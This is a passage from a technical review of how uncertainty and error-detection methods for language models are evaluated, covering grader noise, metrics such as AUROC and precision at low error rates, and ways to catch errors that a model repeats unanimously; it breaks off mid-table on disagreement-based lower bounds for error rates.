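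The same thing happens to a weak model, with the roles of right and wrong answers swapped. At 2 percent accuracy, half of the answers recorded as right are actually wrong, and the AUROC again falls from 0.90 to 0.70.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive a simpler formula, A(1 − 2p) + p, where p is the chance that the grader flips a label. Their derivation assumes that right and wrong outputs are equally common. When A is 0.90 and p is 2 percent, the formula gives 0.88, which is correct at 50 percent accuracy but far too high at 98 percent.

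A 2 percent error rate is low for an automatic grader. Vashurin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge claims in machine-written biographies and checked a sample by hand. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 98 percent of English claims but only 89 percent of Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. If a grader mislabelled 11 percent of the correct answers and 11 percent of the incorrect answers from a model with 98 percent accuracy, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.56.

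Benchmarks can contain mistakes. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of them. In February of that year, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades models' software repairs by running tests on them. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

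Those 138 tasks were 27.6 percent of the benchmark, so at least 16 percent of all its tasks had this flaw. If the flawed tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would score at most 84 percent and all of its recorded errors would be false. No uncertainty score could detect these errors, because the model's solutions would be correct.

The grading mistakes that matter most take little work to correct. In the example with 98 percent accuracy, the grader records about 39 errors in 1,000 outputs. A person who rechecks those 39 can remove the false ones and restore the AUROC to almost exactly 0.90, because the grader missed very few real errors among the other 961. For a weak model, the person would instead recheck the few outputs that the grader marked right.

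### Graders that favour certain scores

Random grading mistakes lower the AUROC of every useful score but on average leave the scores in the same order. Mistakes related to the uncertainty score are more harmful because they can raise one score's AUROC and lower another's.

Answer length often affects both the correctness label and the uncertainty score. Many studies grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches the reference in the same order. The version most of them use penalises extra words, so it often marks a long but correct sentence wrong when the reference is a single name. Sequence probability also falls as an answer gets longer. A long correct answer can therefore get both a "wrong" label and a high uncertainty score, which counts as a successful detection in the AUROC.

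Marking long correct answers as wrong can make a poor uncertainty score look good on a strong model. Suppose half of the recorded errors are real, the other half are long correct answers, and the score rates these long answers as more uncertain than all the others. If its AUROC on the real errors is 0.60, its observed AUROC is the average of 0.60 and 1, or 0.80.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight types of uncertainty score with seven types of grader, on four models and four sets of questions. When the grader relied on overlapping words or on general similarity between texts, answer length alone did about as well as many real uncertainty scores. When another language model did the grading, length came last. They suggest that this length bias inflated the rank of sequence probability in an earlier LM-Polygraph study. The later benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues relies mainly on language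 models as graders, so this objection applies less to its favourable results for sequence probability.

Santilli and colleagues also had four people grade 450 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 to 0.86 between the people, and 0.80 to 0.85 between the people and a language model given a grading prompt. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, a common choice in earlier studies, had a kappa of 0. The answers were full sentences and the references were short, so nearly every answer fell below the threshold.

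Grading with a language model does not entirely remove the problem. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model grades the answers and produces the uncertainty scores, its grading mistakes may be correlated with those scores. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that changing only the grading model and prompt could make AUROCs vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Averaging the AUROCs from four graders roughly halved this variation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

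They also showed that researchers can make a score look much better through their choice of grader. A simple score based on the least probable token in the answer was among the three best scores in 12.5 percent of comparisons when they averaged over several language-model graders, but in 50 percent when they picked the most favourable grader each time.

Disagreement between graders can also reveal faulty questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues found obvious labelling problems in most of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their graders disagreed most. One question asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "wild cat". A strong model would answer "wild cats" every time, and a strict grader would mark every answer wrong.

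### How many alarms are right

An operator also needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of errors and also flags 10 percent of correct outputs. If 30 percent of outputs are wrong, then in 1,000 outputs it flags 240 errors and 70 correct outputs, so its precision is 77 percent. If only 1 percent are wrong, it flags 8 errors and 99 correct outputs, and its precision falls to 7 percent.

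| Outputs that are wrong | Errors flagged per 10,000 outputs | Right outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 | 700 | 77% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

The detector separates right from wrong outputs equally well in every row. It may be worth using even at a precision of 7 percent, because a reviewer who checks the 11 percent of outputs it flags finds 80 percent of the errors. A random selection of the same size would contain only 11 percent of them. But the 80 percent figure assumes that the reviewer recognises every flagged error, and a reviewer who sees more than 12 false alarms for each real error may stop reading carefully.

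If only 1 percent of a weak model's answers are right, and a rule keeps 80 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones, then only about 7 percent of the kept answers are right. An uncertainty score can therefore have a good AUROC on a very weak model even though most of the answers it selects are wrong.

When errors are rare, only thresholds with few false alarms are practical. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong and the detector catches 80 percent of them, it can flag at most about 0.8 percent of the correct outputs before more than half of its alarms are false. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate uncertainty scores, therefore recommends reporting the share of errors caught at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. It takes the idea from research on privacy attacks, where an attack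 that reliably exposes a few people is serious even if it does no better than chance on average.

This measure fits the operator's problem better but needs even more data. On GPQA-Diamond, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means flagging about two of the 190 correct answers, so one more or one fewer changes that rate by half. If the detector catches six of the eight errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 35 to 97 percent.

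### Measures that change with accuracy

Several other measures summarise a score across all thresholds, but some of them also depend on how often the model is right.

The precision-recall area averages the precision of the alarms as the detector catches a growing share of the errors. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the preferred measure when one class is rare, since it drops when false alarms outnumber correct ones. However, *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that a random score has an area equal to the error rate. The area can therefore be higher because the detector is better or because the model makes more errors.

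In Vashurin and colleagues' tests on biographies, the best score had an AUROC of 0.73 and a precision-recall area of 0.30 in Arabic. In Russian, its AUROC was lower, at 0.67, but its precision-recall area was 0.80. Scores with AUROCs just below 0.5 had areas of 0.14 in Arabic and 0.63 in Russian, so most of the difference in area did not come from how well the score worked.

The risk-coverage area is the average error rate among the outputs a system keeps (the risk) as the share it keeps (the coverage) goes from 0 to 100 percent. A lower area is better. A random score has an area equal to the model's error rate e, and a perfect score has an area of e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). The accuracy-rejection area, another common measure, is 1 minus the risk-coverage area.

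*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the risk-coverage area gives too much weight to confident errors. Suppose one output in 100 is wrong. If that output has the lowest uncertainty score, the system keeps it at every coverage level, and the area is 0.052. If nine correct outputs have lower scores, the area falls to 0.024, although the AUROC rises only from 0 to 0.09. On a strong model, a few unanimous errors can therefore account for most of the area.

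The paper proposes counting errors as a share of all outputs instead of only those kept. The resulting generalised area is

e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + ½e²

This expression shows how much of the result comes from the model's error rate and how much from the ranking.

The prediction rejection ratio rescales the accuracy-rejection area so that a random score gets 0 and a perfect score gets 1:

PRR = (area for the score − area for a random score) / (area for a perfect score − area for a random score)

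Vashurin and colleagues prefer the ratio partly because it can use a continuous quality grade, which avoids an arbitrary threshold between right and wrong. Its end points do not depend on accuracy, but it is still sensitive to confident errors. In the example with one error in 100 outputs, the ratio is about −4 when the error has the lowest uncertainty score. If the ratio used the generalised area instead, it would equal 2 × AUROC − 1 at any accuracy.

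| Measure | Random score, 70% accuracy | Perfect score, 70% accuracy | Random score, 99% accuracy | Perfect score, 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.30 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Risk-coverage area | 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Generalised area | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A 99 percent accurate model with a random uncertainty score has a risk-coverage area of 0.01, which is better than the 0.050 of a 70 percent accurate model with a perfect score. That ranking of the two systems is sensible, but it doesn't measure whether the strong model's uncertainty score works.

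### Comparing models with different errors

The AUROC keeps the same scale at every accuracy, but Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that AUROCs from different models should not be compared directly. They point out that each model makes its own errors, so a detector for one model solves a different classification problem from a detector for another, even on the same questions.

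Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, started with an image classifier that was right on 95.3 percent of 10,000 pictures. They changed the 300 correct answers it was least certain about to wrong ones and left everything else the same. Accuracy fell to 92.3 percent, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 and the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.43 to 0.92, because the most uncertain correct answers were now errors. The area under the risk-coverage curve was the only one of these uncertainty measures that got worse when accuracy fell.

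The reverse of this example often happens as models improve. If developers correct the outputs a model is least certain about, the AUROC can fall even though the model has improved and its uncertainty scores have not changed. Majority voting has a similar effect because it removes errors on which the samples disagree.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) disputes that this makes the AUROC misleading, arguing that the altered classifier's scores do separate its right and wrong answers better. In its tests of 523 image classifiers, AUROC and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (0.03), and the classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence that inaccurate models do not generally get higher AUROCs, although this may not hold for language models.

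Both sides can be right because they ask different questions. Comparing AUROCs across models can show which model's errors are easier to detect, but not which model is safer to use or which scoring method is better. To compare scoring methods, a researcher should apply them to the same outputs of the same model. Ding and colleagues prove that when accuracy is equal, a score whose ROC curve is never below another's also has a risk-coverage curve that is never worse.

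An operator choosing between whole systems can compare how many errors remain undetected and how many outputs a reviewer must check. Suppose one model is wrong 2 percent of the time and its detector catches half of the errors, while another is wrong 10 percent of the time and its detector catches 80 percent. If both detectors also flag 10 percent of correct outputs, their AUROCs are 0.70 and 0.85. The first system has the worse detector, but it leaves undetected errors in 1 percent of all outputs and sends 11 percent to a reviewer, compared with 2 percent and 17 percent for the second.

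### What to report

Researchers testing a detector should report the number of right and wrong outputs, not just the accuracy and the AUROC, so that readers can work out an approximate confidence interval even if none is given. They should also check a sample of the grades by hand and report the grader's error rate separately for outputs it marked right and outputs it marked wrong, because a single overall rate hides grading errors in the rarer class.

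An evaluation also needs to specify which output the grader judged, because a score can detect errors in a model's first answer but miss those that remain after a majority vote. The number of samples, the temperature and the rule for handling ties also affect the result.

For example, a report might state that researchers drew ten samples at temperature 1 for each of 1,000 questions and graded the majority answer. The grader marked 39 answers wrong, but a person who rechecked them found that 19 were right. On the remaining 20 errors and 980 right answers, agreement among the samples had an AUROC of 0.80, with a 95 percent interval from 0.68 to 0.92. At the chosen threshold, the detector caught 13 of the errors and missed seven. It also raised 60 false alarms, so 18 percent of its alarms were correct. An operator can judge from these figures whether the detector is worth using.

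## Finding the errors on which all samples agree

Agreement and semantic entropy cannot distinguish errors on which all samples agree from unanimous correct answers, which make up most of a strong model's output. To find these errors, an operator can draw more samples, change the input, read other signals from the same model, consult a second model, or check the answer against something outside any model. Each method generally takes more resources than the one before it.

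### Drawing more samples

Some errors look unanimous only because the operator drew too few samples. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q each time, all k samples give that answer with probability qᵏ.

| Chance of repeating the error, q | All 5 samples repeat it | All 15 repeat it | All 50 repeat it | Samples for a 95% chance of a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.00001 | 14 |
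| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |

Fifteen identical wrong answers are weak evidence that a model will always give that answer. An error with q = 0.82 still has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in all 15 samples. Some of the errors that *Too Consistent to Detect* counted as unanimous after 15 samples would therefore probably not be unanimous after 50.

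Drawing more samples also makes disagreement more likely when the model's answer is right, so it helps to count how many samples differ from the most common answer. For the earlier model, which repeats its wrong answers with probability 0.90 and its right ones with probability 0.99, flagging any disagreement among 50 samples catches 99.5 percent of the errors but also flags 39 percent of the right answers. Flagging only questions where at least three samples differ from the most common answer catches 89 percent of the errors and flags 1.4 percent of the right answers.

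If half of a model's errors are fixed (q = 1) and the other half have q = 0.9, the share of errors on which all samples agree falls from 80 percent with 5 samples to 60 percent with 15 samples and 50 percent with 50 samples, and then stays there. An operator who already has some labelled errors can resample those questions and see where the share levels off.

Some real errors recur in almost every sample. Ding found several GPQA questions on which every participant who ran them got the same wrong answer in all 50 samples. On two of these questions, the listed answer was B, but every participant got C, even with different models and prompts.

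Ding also simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. It used 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with no increase in majority-vote errors. The rule saves money when the aim is to choose an answer, but it stops early on the questions where unanimous errors occur. To find those errors, an operator would have to use the extra samples on questions where the first few answers agree.

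### Changing the input

When all samples come from the same prompt, any flaw in that prompt affects them all. Shuffling the options and comparing the content of the answers can expose errors caused by the model's bias toward a certain position.

Ding's shuffling test used 12 GPQA questions for each correct letter, with 50 samples for the original order of the answer options and 50 for each of two random orders. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29 and GPT-4.1's from 0.46 to 0.39. The confidence intervals for mini overlap (0.35 to 0.65 and 0.19 to 0.41), so the size of its drop is uncertain. Both models chose option D only about 15 percent of the time, whatever it contained.

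The drops in accuracy show that shuffling the options changes right answers as well as wrong ones. Flagging a right answer that depends on the order of the options adds to the reviewer's work, but it is not entirely a false alarm, because the answer was partly luck.

An answer that stays the same after shuffling can still be wrong. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on 56 percent of questions, but its accuracy in the shuffled orders was only 39 percent. Even if every correct answer in the shuffled orders was among the stable ones, at least 30 percent of the stable answers must have been wrong. Those errors depend on the content of the question, and no reordering will reveal them.

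Another way to change the input is to change the answer options. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, tested 12 models that read both images and text on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images. One version of each question added the option "None of the options is correct". Another replaced the right answer with that option, which made it the correct choice. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points in the first version and by 12 to 33 points in the second. Replacing the right answer rarely raised average uncertainty, so the models usually chose a wrong option with about as much confidence as before.

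However, uncertainty on the original question helped predict which right answers would change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, about a quarter of the right answers became wrong when the extra option appeared. The probability of the chosen option letter predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.80, and agreement among ten samples predicted them with an AUROC of 0.77. When the new option replaced the right answer, the AUROCs were 0.65 and 0.59. Fazla and colleagues consider this too weak for judging individual answers.

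The answers that change under a new format tend to be the ones on which the samples already disagreed, which is discouraging for anyone looking for unanimous errors. Fazla and colleagues report the same pattern among wrong answers, where the most uncertain were the most likely to become right. Changing the input therefore exposes some errors that repeated sampling misses, but probably the fewest among the answers the model repeats most consistently. In practice, an operator can add an option to any question but can replace the right option only if they know which one it is.

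### Other signals from the same model

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that a model's token probabilities often reveal no doubt when all samples agree on a wrong answer, even if the model can produce the right one. They selected trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked the same questions after a short introduction. In one version, a child wanted help with a school project. In the other, two students were taking a test, and the text contained deliberate spelling mistakes. The models now got some of the questions wrong.

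The experimenters measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the next most likely token and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10 and 40 percent of the errors fell on the certain side. About a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability above 0.5 in Mistral-7B and above 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. The experimenters also used such measures to decide which answers to withhold, and they missed the most errors when they relied on disagreement among samples.

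Of all the certain errors that a model made in either setting, 7 to 36 percent appeared in both, compared with 2 to 13 percent for random subsets of its errors, so the certain errors were not just noise. By design, the model had answered all these questions correctly in the plain prompt, so asking each question with and without its surrounding text would have exposed the errors. That test would miss errors that the model makes under every wording, which Simhi and colleagues left out of their study.

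Other signals have not done much better than agreement. Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Their correlations with correctness were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19 respectively, with wide confidence intervals. Combining all three gave a correlation of 0.30.

Althoubi found that a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's output detected errors on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.81. After he removed the effect of output length, the AUROC fell to 0.47. Longer outputs were more often wrong and contained more words of every kind, so the hedging count added no information beyond length.

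Weighting votes by such signals cannot correct a unanimous error, because identical votes give the same winner under any weighting. This partly explains why none of Althoubi's 280 combinations beat a plain vote. Only five reached the usual level of statistical significance before correction for multiple tests, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The signals may still be useful for flagging doubtful answers rather than choosing between answers.

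An operator with labelled answers can also recalibrate a score. Srey and colleagues trained a small neural network to convert a raw score into the probability that an answer is right. This can repair a score that tends to rate wrong answers as less uncertain than right ones. For Gemma-2-9B on PopQA, a score based on how hidden states change between layers had an AUROC of 0.175, and the network raised it to 0.82. Reversing the score would have given 0.825, so the network only needed to learn the direction. For Qwen-3-4B on SciQ, the network raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.44 to 0.69. Reversal would have given only 0.56, so the error rate apparently did not rise or fall steadily with the score.

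If every question on which the samples agree has an entropy of zero, recalibration gives them all the same probability, because a function of one score gives equal outputs for equal inputs. The operator may learn that 3 percent of unanimous answers are wrong, but not which ones. The mutual information bound implies that no mapping can add information the score lacks. A second score can distinguish between answers that tie on the first, and Srey and colleagues got better separation by giving the network two scores from different sources, such as hidden states and stated confidence.

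With 128 labelled answers, the average change in AUROC for Ministral-3-8B ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of five, depending on the dataset. Labelled errors are hard to get for a strong model, because a model that is right 99 percent of the time makes only about one error in 128 answers, which is too few to learn from. Using labels from another task is risky, since a network trained on SciQ lowered the average AUROC on PopQA by six points.

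### Asking a second model

A second model may not have learned the same falsehood. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6 percent of the unanimous errors made by Qwen2.5 14B. Suppose a detector flags every unanimous Qwen answer that Llama doesn't consistently repeat. The formula for the simplest detector gives its AUROC, where a and s are now the shares of Qwen's right and wrong unanimous answers that Llama consistently repeats. With s = 0.096, the AUROC is 0.90 if Llama repeats 90 percent of the right answers and 0.80 if it repeats 70 percent.

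The experimenters built a detector that only requires the second model to read. They gave it the question and the first model's answer, trained a probe on its hidden states and combined the result with the first model's own probe:

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe)

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, by testing values on separate labelled data. The table gives AUROCs on the earlier test sets of unanimous errors, with probes trained and tested on questions from the same dataset.

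| Model that answered | Questions | Own probe | With the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SciQ | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | trivia | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SciQ | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | trivia | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | SciQ | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | trivia | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 12B | SciQ | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 12B | trivia | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The average gain was 0.06, and it rose to 0.08 when the probes were tested on a dataset they had not trained on. These gains are useful, but the second model was nearly always larger than the first, and the gain depended on its size. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, while adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. When the second model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best λ was 1, so the first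 model's own probe contributed nothing.

The operator of one of the strongest models has no larger model to help find its errors. The result with the small Llama suggests that a weaker model still helps a little, but that gain of 0.02 comes from one pair of models on one dataset.

Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposes a method that needs no labels or training and aims specifically at confident errors. A second model reads the answer, and the score measures how surprising it finds the tokens. For an answer with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the usual measure of surprise is perplexity,

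perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ))

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the second model gives to token i after reading the question and the earlier tokens. If the answer is a single token to which the second model gives probability 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1. If the probability is 0.02, the perplexity is 50, however certain the first model was. A variant uses the second model's entropy at each position instead.

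Either score takes one pass through the second model, which generates no text, and the operator doesn't need the first model's probabilities. Perplexity probably has the same paraphrase problem as other probability scores, because the second model also assigns low probability to a right answer that is worded unusually. Perplexity also misses an error if the second model assigns high probability to the same wrong answer.

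### Errors that models share

A second model's opinion helps less the more often the two models make the same errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. To account for habits such as avoiding option D, he calculated how often their wrong answers would match if each model's wrong letters were distributed randomly across the questions.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Share matching | Expected by chance |
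|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus, which missed only 12 of the questions that GPT-4.1 missed. Agreement was mostly high on the questions that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both missed. It averaged between 0.84 and 0.93 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.70 and 0.87 for the Claude models.

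If GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, as it was in Ding's larger tests, then Haiku and Sonnet each repeated roughly 40 percent of its errors and Opus about a quarter. These shares are far higher than the 9.6 percent in *Too Consistent to Detect*, which counts only errors that the second model repeated consistently. The difference may also come from the questions, since GPQA offers only three wrong options, some of them designed to mislead, whereas the Qwen and Llama models wrote their own answers to easier questions. An operator would therefore need to measure the overlap on their own task.

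Larger comparisons suggest that models' errors overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer, using 349 models on one collection of tests and 71 on another. When both models got a question wrong, they were more likely to have chosen the same answer if either was more accurate overall, and especially if both were. Their wrong answers also matched more often if the models shared a developer or architecture, or were similar in size. In one extreme case, two Llama models gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong, because one was the other with the ability to read images added. A second model is therefore most useful as a check when it is unrelated to the first.

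Shared errors hurt a majority vote more than they hurt an error detector. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

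The best model was therefore wrong on 9.5 percent of questions, and all 15 were wrong on 1.6 percent. Some other model was right on the remaining 7.9 percent, so at least one other model disagreed with the best model on 83 percent of its errors. An operator could catch all of these errors by flagging any disagreement among the 15, but would also flag every question that the best model got right and any other model got wrong. The vote and the best model must have differed on at least 6 percent of questions where the best model was right.

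When nearly every model gives the same wrong answer, the question itself may be flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 of MMLU-Pro's more than 12,000 questions wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, and in six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Most of the 160 had a single correct answer that matched the key, so this explanation applies mainly when agreement is nearly total. An operator should check the key before treating such a case as a shared misconception.

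### Verifiers that read the reasoning

A second model can also act as a verifier, which works through the question and the proposed solution in writing and then gives a verdict. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 models check solutions by all 15, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on knowledge and reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

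Most verifiers reliably accepted correct solutions, but they missed more errors when the solutions came from stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B. By the formula for the simplest detector, this verifier's AUROC could be at most 0.84 for the weaker model and 0.585 for the stronger one, even if it had accepted every correct solution.

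Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the verifier, so shared errors may explain part of the drop. They cannot explain all of it, because the same trend appeared with nearly every verifier and in all three subjects. Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound.

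Using a larger verifier did not solve this. With strong models' solutions, filtering by either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised the accuracy of the remaining solutions by at most about ten points. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, which goes wrong on hard problems. In the hard group, the verifier had compared 39 percent of the correct solutions it rejected with a faulty solution it had produced itself.

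Zhou and colleagues did not separate unanimous errors from others, but their tests suggest that a strong model's remaining errors, which are often unanimous, are also harder for another model to recognise.

To save money, some systems use a second model only when the first model's samples disagree, so every unanimous error reaches the user. Ding simulated such a system on GPQA with three sizes of GPT-4.1. Passing low-agreement questions to another model gave an accuracy of at most 0.36, compared with 0.40 for always using the mid-sized model, partly because the largest model was no more accurate. To catch unanimous errors, the operator has to send the second model at least some of the questions on which the first model's samples all agree.

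### Checks outside the model

If the task allows an outside check, it can expose an error with q = 1 on the first attempt, because the check does not depend on how often a model repeats an answer or how many other models share it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of factoring a large number, where finding the factors is hard but multiplying them to check the result is trivial. A program can likewise substitute a proposed solution into an equation or check a timetable for clashes.

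Checking computer programs means running them, which requires a safe place to execute the code and, more importantly, inputs with known correct outputs. Comparing the programs' outputs only with one another still measures agreement, so it could not have exposed DeepSeek-Coder's repeated misreading of the request for even digits. A test on the range from 10 to 14, where the correct output is an empty list, would have caught it. Someone who understands the request has to write that test, because the same model may build its misreading into the expected output.

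Retrieval is the appropriate check for factual claims. It means searching a collection of documents and comparing the answer with them. The collection must cover the question, be current and be more reliable than the model on that subject. An open web search may return the same misconception that the model learned from human writing, while a maintained register of drug interactions or court decisions is less likely to. The system must also judge whether a passage supports the answer. If it uses another language model for this, that model may make some of the same errors as the first, though judging a passage is usually easier than recalling a fact. When the search finds nothing relevant, the answer remains unchecked.

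Mathematical proofs allow the strictest check, because a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The proof must be in the assistant's formal language, and translating an ordinary argument into it can take far more work than reading the argument. The assistant also checks only the statement it receives, so a model that leaves out a condition when it translates the problem can produce a valid proof of a different theorem. Someone who understands the original problem still has to compare it with the formal statement, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

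## Estimating the risk that the score leaves unseen

However many of these checks an operator runs, some outputs will reach users unchecked, and someone has to estimate how many of them are wrong. The uncertainty score alone is not enough for this estimate. It flags every output when a model's samples disagree on every question, and none when they always agree, even if the model repeats the same mistake in every sample. Disagreement sets a minimum for the error rate, and grading a random sample of unanimous outputs sets a maximum.

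### A minimum from disagreement

When a question has only one right answer, two different answers cannot both be right. Let E be the chance that a sampled answer is wrong, and D the chance that two samples for the same question differ. Whenever two samples differ, at least one of them is wrong, and the chance that at least one of two samples is wrong is at most E + E. Therefore D ≤ 2E, or

E ≥ D/2

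Suppose ten samples split six, three and one among three answers. Of the 45 possible pairs, 27 differ, so D is 0.6 and the error rate is at least 30 percent. Counting samples gives a higher minimum here, 40 percent, because at most six of the ten can be right.

A weak model with an average disagreement of 0.6 is therefore wrong in at least 30 percent of its samples, and a strong model with a disagreement of 0.01 is wrong in at least 0.5 percent. Disagreement doesn't set an upper limit on either error rate. This matters little for the weak model, because an error rate of 30 percent may already rule out using it without review. But the strong model's true error rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 100 percent, because a model that gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked a question has almost no disagreement.

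The minimum applies to single samples, not to majority votes. A model that gives the right answer in 63 percent of its samples and a different wrong answer in each of the rest also has a disagreement of 0.6, but a majority vote over many samples would nearly always be right.

The inequality also fails if two different answers are both acceptable, or if the procedure that groups answers by meaning separates two that mean the same thing. Grouping errors at the rate Kuhn and colleagues measured could explain all of a disagreement of 0.01, but not all of a disagreement of 0.6.

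The same limits apply when several models judge the same material. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) used graders' disagreements on 25 comparisons of model outputs to prove that at least one grader was at most about 46 percent accurate on at least one type of label. The proof needed no answer key, but the paper notes that such reasoning can never show that graders who agree are wrong. *JuryProbe* (2026) makes the same point about panels of three models that judge factual claims and forward only the ones they disagree on.

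### How much disagreement finds in computer programs

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) proved the inequality for programs and tested it on 16 models. The paper calls D "incoherence", meaning the chance that two programs written for the same task give different outputs on the same input. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 426 MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval tasks. The researchers ran these programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task. They compared the programs' outputs with each other to measure incoherence and with a reference program's outputs to measure error.

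On average, a model's programs disagreed on 69 percent of the MBPP tasks where it made errors and on 66 percent of such HumanEval tasks. Valentin and colleagues describe this as detecting two thirds of incorrect programs with no false positives. The inequality rules out false positives because programs that are all correct cannot disagree. However, a disagreement proves only that at least one of the task's ten programs is wrong, and the one a user receives may be right. Even this conclusion assumes that the task has a single correct behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that some descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference programs wrong.

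The average hides large differences between models, as these HumanEval results show.

| Model | Error rate | Disagreement | Minimum error rate | Tasks with errors detected | Error rate on tasks without disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 28% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 75% | 1.8% |
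| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 72% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 9.8% | 92% | 2.6% |

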